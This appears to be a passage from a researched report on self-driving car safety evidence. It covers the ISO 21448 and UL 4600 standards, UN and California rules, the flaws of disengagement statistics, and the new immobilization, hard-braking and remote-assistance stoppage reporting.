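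By the formula above, driving 50,000 miles without a failure shows only that the policy fails less than once in about 16,700 miles. At exactly that rate, a fleet of 4,488 cars each driving 300 miles a day would have about 80 failures a day. The mileage rule can therefore catch a policy that fails often but can't show that one is safe enough for a large fleet.

### What the standards ask for

ISO 26262, the main safety standard for car electronics, deals with malfunctions. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has malfunctioned but the system's design or perception is not good enough for the scene, as in the Cruise collision.

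ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the designer knows about them. The designer looks for triggering conditions, such as low sun or an oddly towed vehicle, and tests how the system responds. The designer aims to make the known hazardous scenarios acceptably safe and to search until few unknown ones are likely to remain. The standard sets no universal number for "few", so the company has to justify its own target. California has adopted a similar distinction, and the safety case a company describes to the DMV may explain how testing covers "known unsafe and unknown unsafe scenarios".

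*Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) argues that ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 are not enough for highly automated vehicles and that UL 4600 helps fill the gap. UL 4600 is a US standard for evaluating vehicles and other products that operate without human supervision. It sets out what a safety case has to address, but not which tests a car must pass. Koopman, who led the drafting, said in Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*, "We're not standardizing the product." Under UL 4600, a company could argue that its cars slow down enough beside parked vans, but it would have to support each step of that argument with evidence and address known objections, for example that the children in its simulations only walk and never run.

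The United Nations has taken a similar approach. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026. The rules are not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) sent the draft regulation to the participating countries on 30 July, and it takes effect after six months, at the end of January 2027 at the earliest, unless more than one-fifth of them object.

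The United States works under a separate UN agreement, for which the forum adopted a parallel technical regulation. NHTSA asked for public comments on the draft in its *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026). According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), this version calls for virtual, track and real-world tests, a safety case, and monitoring after release. GlobalAutoRegs also reports that an amendment proposed two weeks before the vote would require manufacturers to document the limits of each simulation tool and describe how the system falls back after a failure.

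A co-chair of the group that drafted both texts said in March that the texts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria", according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Neither text therefore relies solely on a fixed list of occlusion tests that every car must pass.

### California's questions about stopping

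California's 2026 rules ask directly how a car reaches a minimal risk condition. Under California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.8 Regulations*, a company that applies to deploy driverless cars has to describe:

- how the system identifies bad weather that requires a minimal risk condition
- how it reacts outside its operational design domain, for example by falling back on its own or at a remote human's request
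- what happens if the remote link fails or degrades
- what the company's staff do once a car has reached the minimal risk condition
- how a car with a dangerous system failure comes to a controlled stop, away from active lanes where practicable

These questions would have been useful before the San Antonio flood. But a company could answer them well for weather and broken parts and still say little about how its vehicle handles uncertainty on a dry day with every sensor working. A DMV reviewer could also ask what level of uncertainty makes the vehicle stop, and request test results that cover both proceeding wrongly and stopping needlessly.

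### Whether to trust the company's safety case

The main argument for relying on a safety case is that no fixed set of tests suits every vehicle. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* states that no single overarching safety standard exists for automated driving and that the department does not want to prescribe one. A company also knows its own system's weaknesses better than an outsider does, and it can run millions of simulations, while an independent laboratory might manage a few hundred track runs. A fixed test also gives companies a reason to build cars to pass it, so a car could stop for every dummy behind a van and still drive into floodwater.

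Those who want independent tests reply that the company chooses the scenes, sets the targets and gains from a favourable conclusion. Outsiders often can't check the result. California's DMV asks companies to describe how the evidence supports the safety case, because the full evidence may be "highly technical and voluminous". The department may consult third-party experts but doesn't have to. Safe Autonomy's *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* says that UL 4600 doesn't require companies to disclose technical details to the public. An assessment report states how far a safety case conforms to the standard without revealing its contents. Companies have a reason for secrecy, since a safety case may reveal how their software works, a worry Inside Global Tech raises about California's outside reviewers. But the DMV complained that Cruise had not disclosed the dragging,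 which gives regulators some reason to want evidence that doesn't pass through the company first.

The two sides are partly arguing about different tasks. An independent laboratory can't establish that a car is safe. If a car entered a closed lane in one of every 1,000 work zones, 100 track runs would have a 90% chance of finding nothing wrong. But a single failure can refute a claim in the safety case, and a laboratory can find one without access to the source code. Independent tests are therefore most useful for checking specific claims, using scenes that the company hasn't seen and where a mistake would be worst. For example, before Waymo resumed freeway trips in June 2026, even a small outside test with unfamiliar arrangements of cones would have given the public some evidence about the new software, though it might have missed the failures that followed in the autumn.

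Some regulators already combine the two. A 2022 European Union regulation sets performance tests and supplements them with the manufacturer's safety documentation "given the complexity of automated driving systems", according to EUR-Lex. China published a mandatory national standard on 30 July 2026, which applies to new types of vehicle from July 2027, GlobalAutoRegs reports. China's representative had told a UN meeting in January that the national rules would add more detail to the UN draft. The UN text may also change, as proposals in October for its next phase listed testing safety cases and generating evidence among the items that need more work, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

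## Reading the operating record

Outsiders learn how self-driving cars behave on public roads mostly from the reports that companies must file. For about a decade, the best-known were California's yearly disengagement reports. A disengagement happens when a car leaves autonomous mode during testing because of a failure or a safety concern, usually with a test driver taking over. Claims Journal (2020) described the reports as the only standardized measure of the technology, although the companies that filed them questioned their value.

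Every company with a California testing permit had to file reports. The last set covers December 2024 to November 2025, when companies drove more than 9 million test miles, according to California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026). About 4.19 million of those miles were driverless, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee. The year before, about 550,000 of 4.5 million test miles were driverless, according to California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025).

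The disengagement reports left out simulations, private roads and other states. They also left out commercial service, which companies run under a separate deployment permit, and this was probably because the DMV used the reports to follow a system's development and a driverless taxi has no test driver to take over. Leaving out commercial service excluded most of the driving. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo drove 33.3 million miles in California in the third quarter of 2026. A 2024 bill, *CA AB3061* (California Legislature), would have required disengagement reports for both testing and commercial service, but it did not become law.

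### What the last reports contained

The table gives figures for three companies, taken from *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go*, a summary of the DMV data by the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog.

| Company | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |
| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |
| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |

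These figures probably cover only tests with a driver in the car. The three companies' miles add up to 4.7 million, which is close to what remains of the 9 million after subtracting the driverless miles.

Nuro's average of one takeover every 646 miles does not support Consumer Watchdog's conclusion that its cars could not go 700 miles without human intervention. If takeovers happened at random at that rate, about a third of all 700-mile stretches would have none. Zoox's figure is also less exact than it looks because it is based on only 20 events. Given chance variation, the underlying rate could be anywhere from one event in about 39,000 miles to one in 99,000.

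Nuro had averaged 2,044 miles per disengagement the year before. The totals don't show whether its software got worse, its cars moved to harder streets or its test drivers became quicker to take over.

Companies also had to give a reason for each disengagement, but until the end they had no uniform categories. Suppose a car doesn't slow down for a cyclist half hidden by a truck, and the test driver brakes. One company might blame perception because the software detected the cyclist late. Another might blame planning because the car should have slowed beside the truck anyway, and a third might write that the driver was being careful. The share of disengagements blamed on perception therefore depends partly on how companies classify them.

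Even an accurate label of "perception" leaves out what matters most for a doubtful scene, which is how uncertain the software was. The software may have missed a cyclist entirely, which is a confident error, or it may have estimated a 40% chance that someone was there and driven on, which is a bad decision.

### Why the rate misleads

Disengagements per mile equal doubtful scenes per mile multiplied by the share of those scenes in which the test driver takes over, and neither factor depends only on the software.

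Suppose two companies each test identical software for 100,000 miles. Company A drives downtown, where its cars meet 10 doubtful scenes per 1,000 miles, and its cautious drivers take over in half of them. It reports 500 disengagements, or one every 200 miles. Company B drives on quiet suburban roads with one doubtful scene per 1,000 miles, and its lax drivers take over in 5% of them. It reports 5 disengagements, or one every 20,000 miles.

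Company B looks 100 times better, although its software is the same and its drivers are more likely to miss a real danger. Company A could improve its figure by moving to easier streets or by telling its drivers to wait longer before they step in. The second change would make its testing more dangerous.

Companies could also count takeovers differently. The old definition covered a takeover when "the safe operation of the vehicle requires" it. A company could replay a takeover in simulation, find that the car would not have crashed, and decide that safety had not required the takeover. If Company A excluded 90% of its takeovers this way, it would report 50 instead of 500.

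California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025), which explains an early draft of the new rules, proposed that companies report disengagements regardless of what their simulations showed. This would have kept many uncertain moments that ended well in the record. Such moments are useful evidence because a car that passes a parked truck too fast usually does so without a crash.

The California DMV warned that the reports "are not designed for comparative analysis across companies", and that warning applies to the table above. Comparing one company with its own past is safer, but only if it still drives on the same streets, gives its drivers the same instructions and counts in the same way.

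### What replaced the reports

The draft would have kept disengagement reports, made them monthly and sorted disengagements in driver-supervised tests into four categories. One was for cases where the system itself carried out a fallback to reach a minimal risk condition, which would have shown when a car chose to stop. The final rules, in force since 28 April 2026, dropped disengagement reports altogether. Companies now report the following:

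- **Immobilizations.** A driverless car has stopped in an active lane and can't continue, so that someone must retrieve it or a human must drive it, on the spot or remotely.
- **System failures.** A malfunction keeps the system from driving reliably, and a human in the car takes over.
- **Braking events.** The car brakes at more than 5 m/s² for at least half a second and loses at least 3 m/s (about 7 mph), on a road with a speed limit of 35 mph or more.
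- **Miles traveled**, which make it possible to calculate rates for the other three.

What a company owes depends on its permit, as California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026) sets out.

| Report | Testing with a driver | Driverless testing | Commercial service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immobilizations | None | Monthly | Quarterly |
| System failures | Monthly | None | Quarterly, if a person in the car took over |
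| Braking events | Monthly | Monthly | None |
| Miles traveled | Monthly | Monthly | Quarterly |

Companies must report collisions under every permit. Monthly reporting began on 26 August 2026, and the first quarterly reports were due by 30 September. As of early December, the DMV does not appear to have published any figures from these reports.

Extending reporting to commercial service is a clear improvement, since most of the miles are driven there. But a driverless robotaxi company in commercial service reports only immobilizations, miles, collisions and any notices from the police. The two measures most likely to show how a car behaves before it gets stuck apply mainly to testing.

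### What the new measures count

The definition of a system failure includes cases where the system's performance is "degraded or inhibited", so it may cover a camera smeared by rain. It probably doesn't cover a test driver braking because the car is passing a row of parked vans too fast, since nothing has malfunctioned. Despite their faults, the old reports could include such a takeover, but the new ones have no obvious place for it.

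Immobilizations are easier to define because a person has to retrieve or drive the car. The California DMV said that remote assistants resolve many stops and that it wanted to focus on the ones they can't. Before the new rules, the DMV learned of such incidents only from social media and news reports, according to the Assembly committee.

This narrow definition doesn't count a car that waits 20 minutes in a junction for a remote answer and then drives on, so it leaves out most of the long stops in the San Francisco blackout of December 2025. If the 63 cars that people are known to have retrieved were the only ones that met the definition, the new measure would have counted about 4% of the 1,593 long stops.

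Companies use California DMV's *Vehicle Immobilizations Reporting Template* (2025) to report the place, speed limit and duration of each immobilization, what they tried first and how the car was finally moved. They also report whether the car blocked emergency vehicles or stood on rail tracks, and whether another of their cars was stuck within 50 metres. The template has no field for the cause, so a company can write only that the car stopped, though it can use the narrative to explain, for example, that the car couldn't interpret a police officer's signals.

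Hard braking is the most ambiguous of the measures. A car may brake hard correctly because a child has run out, late because it was driving too fast to detect a stopped truck in time, or needlessly because it mistook a shadow for an obstacle. The company has to report what type of object the software perceived, which helps distinguish these cases. The draft included "no recognized object" as a possible answer, which would have been especially useful for finding needless braking.

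The DMV based its draft threshold on studies of human drivers and insurers' experience. One study it cites found that braking at 0.47 g, or about 4.6 m/s², was the best cut-off for identifying problematic drivers. A human who often brakes that hard probably notices hazards late. It is less clear that the same cut-off suits software, which reacts quickly but may brake for things that aren't there.

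Needless braking is a concern because the car behind may not stop in time. The Assembly committee cites a study in which 58% of the self-driving car crashes reported to the DMV from 2018 to 2022 were rear-end collisions. That figure doesn't show how many of the collisions followed unnecessary braking, and the drivers behind may have been at fault in many of them.

The speed-limit condition excludes the streets where hidden pedestrians are most common. A Waymo hit a girl near a school in Santa Monica where the limit was 25 mph. If the car had braked just as hard and missed her, the braking would not have counted as an event, even in a test. Gentle braking doesn't count on any road. A car that loses 12 m/s by braking at 4 m/s² for three seconds produces no report, while one that brakes at 7 m/s² for half a second does. Leaving out gentle braking is reasonable because it is often the right response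 to doubt, but the reports therefore don't show how often cars do it.

### Requests for human advice

The California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses passenger services, collects some of what the DMV leaves out. Its *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) created a category called a stoppage event, in which a car stops for at least a minimum time and can't proceed without outside assistance. Remote advice counts as assistance.

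Companies give totals and average durations for stops of 30 seconds or more. They report each stop of two minutes or more separately, including whether the car blocked a junction, a crosswalk or a fire station, and how the stop ended.

The commission's staff had first proposed that companies file a report every time a car reached a minimal risk condition. Cruise, Waymo and Zoox wanted to report only the stops where someone had to retrieve the car, and argued that many of the others indicate no problem. San Francisco replied that a record of every call for remote assistance could still be useful. The companies were right that a stop isn't a fault in itself, and punishing every stop would encourage them to let their cars drive on. But a regulator needs a record of all stops to tell the good ones from the needless ones.

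The resulting data partly show how often companies' cars need human help, which the companies refused to tell Senator Markey. Hubbard reports 161,824 stops in which Waymo's remote staff helped a car in California in the third quarter of 2026. That is one every 206 miles, or 4.9 per 1,000 miles, the same rate as in the previous quarter.

In the last disengagement reports, Waymo's test drivers took over only once every 19,234 miles. The two figures together show that a car can go a long way between takeovers and still depend on people much more often. This doesn't mean the cars became less capable, because the figures count different events.

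The count also leaves out the questions that cars send while they keep driving, and it doesn't show whether the human's advice was right or changed the car's action. If the advice changed the action in 1% to 20% of those stops, people altered between about 1,600 and 32,000 decisions in the quarter.

Even deciding whether a stop counts takes some judgement, and the company is the first to make it. If a car receives an answer after 40 seconds, nobody can be sure whether it would have worked out the scene by itself five seconds later.

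Some of the data also remain secret. Waymo voluntarily disclosed its stops during the blackout but said it still claimed confidentiality for the fleet-wide stoppage data in its quarterly reports. SFMTA, San Francisco's transport agency, told the commission that the city's own records can't fully show how the stopped cars affected emergency response.

### Which choices leave a trace

The table compares the four options a car has when its perception is inconclusive with the California reports that could reveal each one.

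| Option | Where it may appear | What remains unseen |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed | Collisions, police notices, hard braking in tests | Risky passes where nothing happened |
| Look again | Nowhere | Waiting, edging forward and changing position |
| Ask | The utilities commission's stoppage data | Questions asked on the move, and wrong answers |
| Stop | Immobilizations and stoppage data | Stops that end without human help |

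The reports cover stopping best, because a blocked lane is easy to notice, and they include cases where a car wrongly kept going mostly when those ended badly. Before the Associated Press reported California's ban on Waymo's driverless freeway trips in November, the company's cars had entered a closed freeway lane without hitting anyone. If a car in commercial service does this and then drives out again, there is no collision or immobilization to report, and the company doesn't have to file a braking report.

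Police notices could add to the operating record. Since 1 July 2026, officers have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance when a self-driving car appears to break a traffic law. The company must send the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer marks it as urgent. The Assembly committee points out that the police don't have to send the DMV a copy, and that it is unclear how the police could check that the company has sent the notice. An officer also has to be there to see the violation.

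### What an inspector would need

To judge how a car behaves under uncertainty, an inspector would need to know how often it was uncertain, what it did each time and what turned out to be there. The current reports give a few of the outcomes without the number of occasions. The most useful additions would be:

- the number of doubtful scenes per 1,000 miles, sorted by cause, such as a blocked view, bad weather or a person directing traffic
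- the option the car chose in each, how long it took, and which software version it was running
- how often a hazard was present when the software estimated a 1%, 5% or 20% chance of one, which would show whether its probabilities are calibrated
- every request for human advice, including those the car made while moving, with the waiting time, the share of answers that changed its action and the share that were wrong
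- the number of stops where nothing required one, with their duration and what they blocked
- how often the car passed a hidden area too fast to stop within the distance it could see to be clear, especially near schools
- how often later review found a hazard that the software had not registered at all

Takeovers by test drivers would still be worth recording, along with the number of doubtful scenes and the instructions the drivers had received. The 2024 bill offered a good model for describing takeovers. According to its text on LegiScan, the bill would have required companies to explain the circumstances in plain language and identify whether the software, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger had ended autonomous mode.

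Several of these measures depend on the software's own estimate of its uncertainty, so an overconfident system would look good. If it should report doubt at one parked van in 50 but does so at only one in 1,000, its record will contain few doubtful scenes and few questions. The inspector also needs scenes selected without that estimate, such as a random sample of ordinary driving or every trip past a school at drop-off time. Even if none of 3,000 randomly chosen passes was too fast, the true share could still be about 0.1%, or 100 such passes a month in a fleet that makes 100,000.

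Companies would object to the work and to the loss of secrecy. Cruise told the utilities commission that even monthly reports would require it to hire more people, and the commission settled on quarterly ones. Sampling would reduce the work, because reviewers need a few thousand scenes rather than every mile. An agency could also examine the footage in private and publish only the rates. The agency would have to choose the sample itself, since a company could leave out the scenes where its cars did worst.
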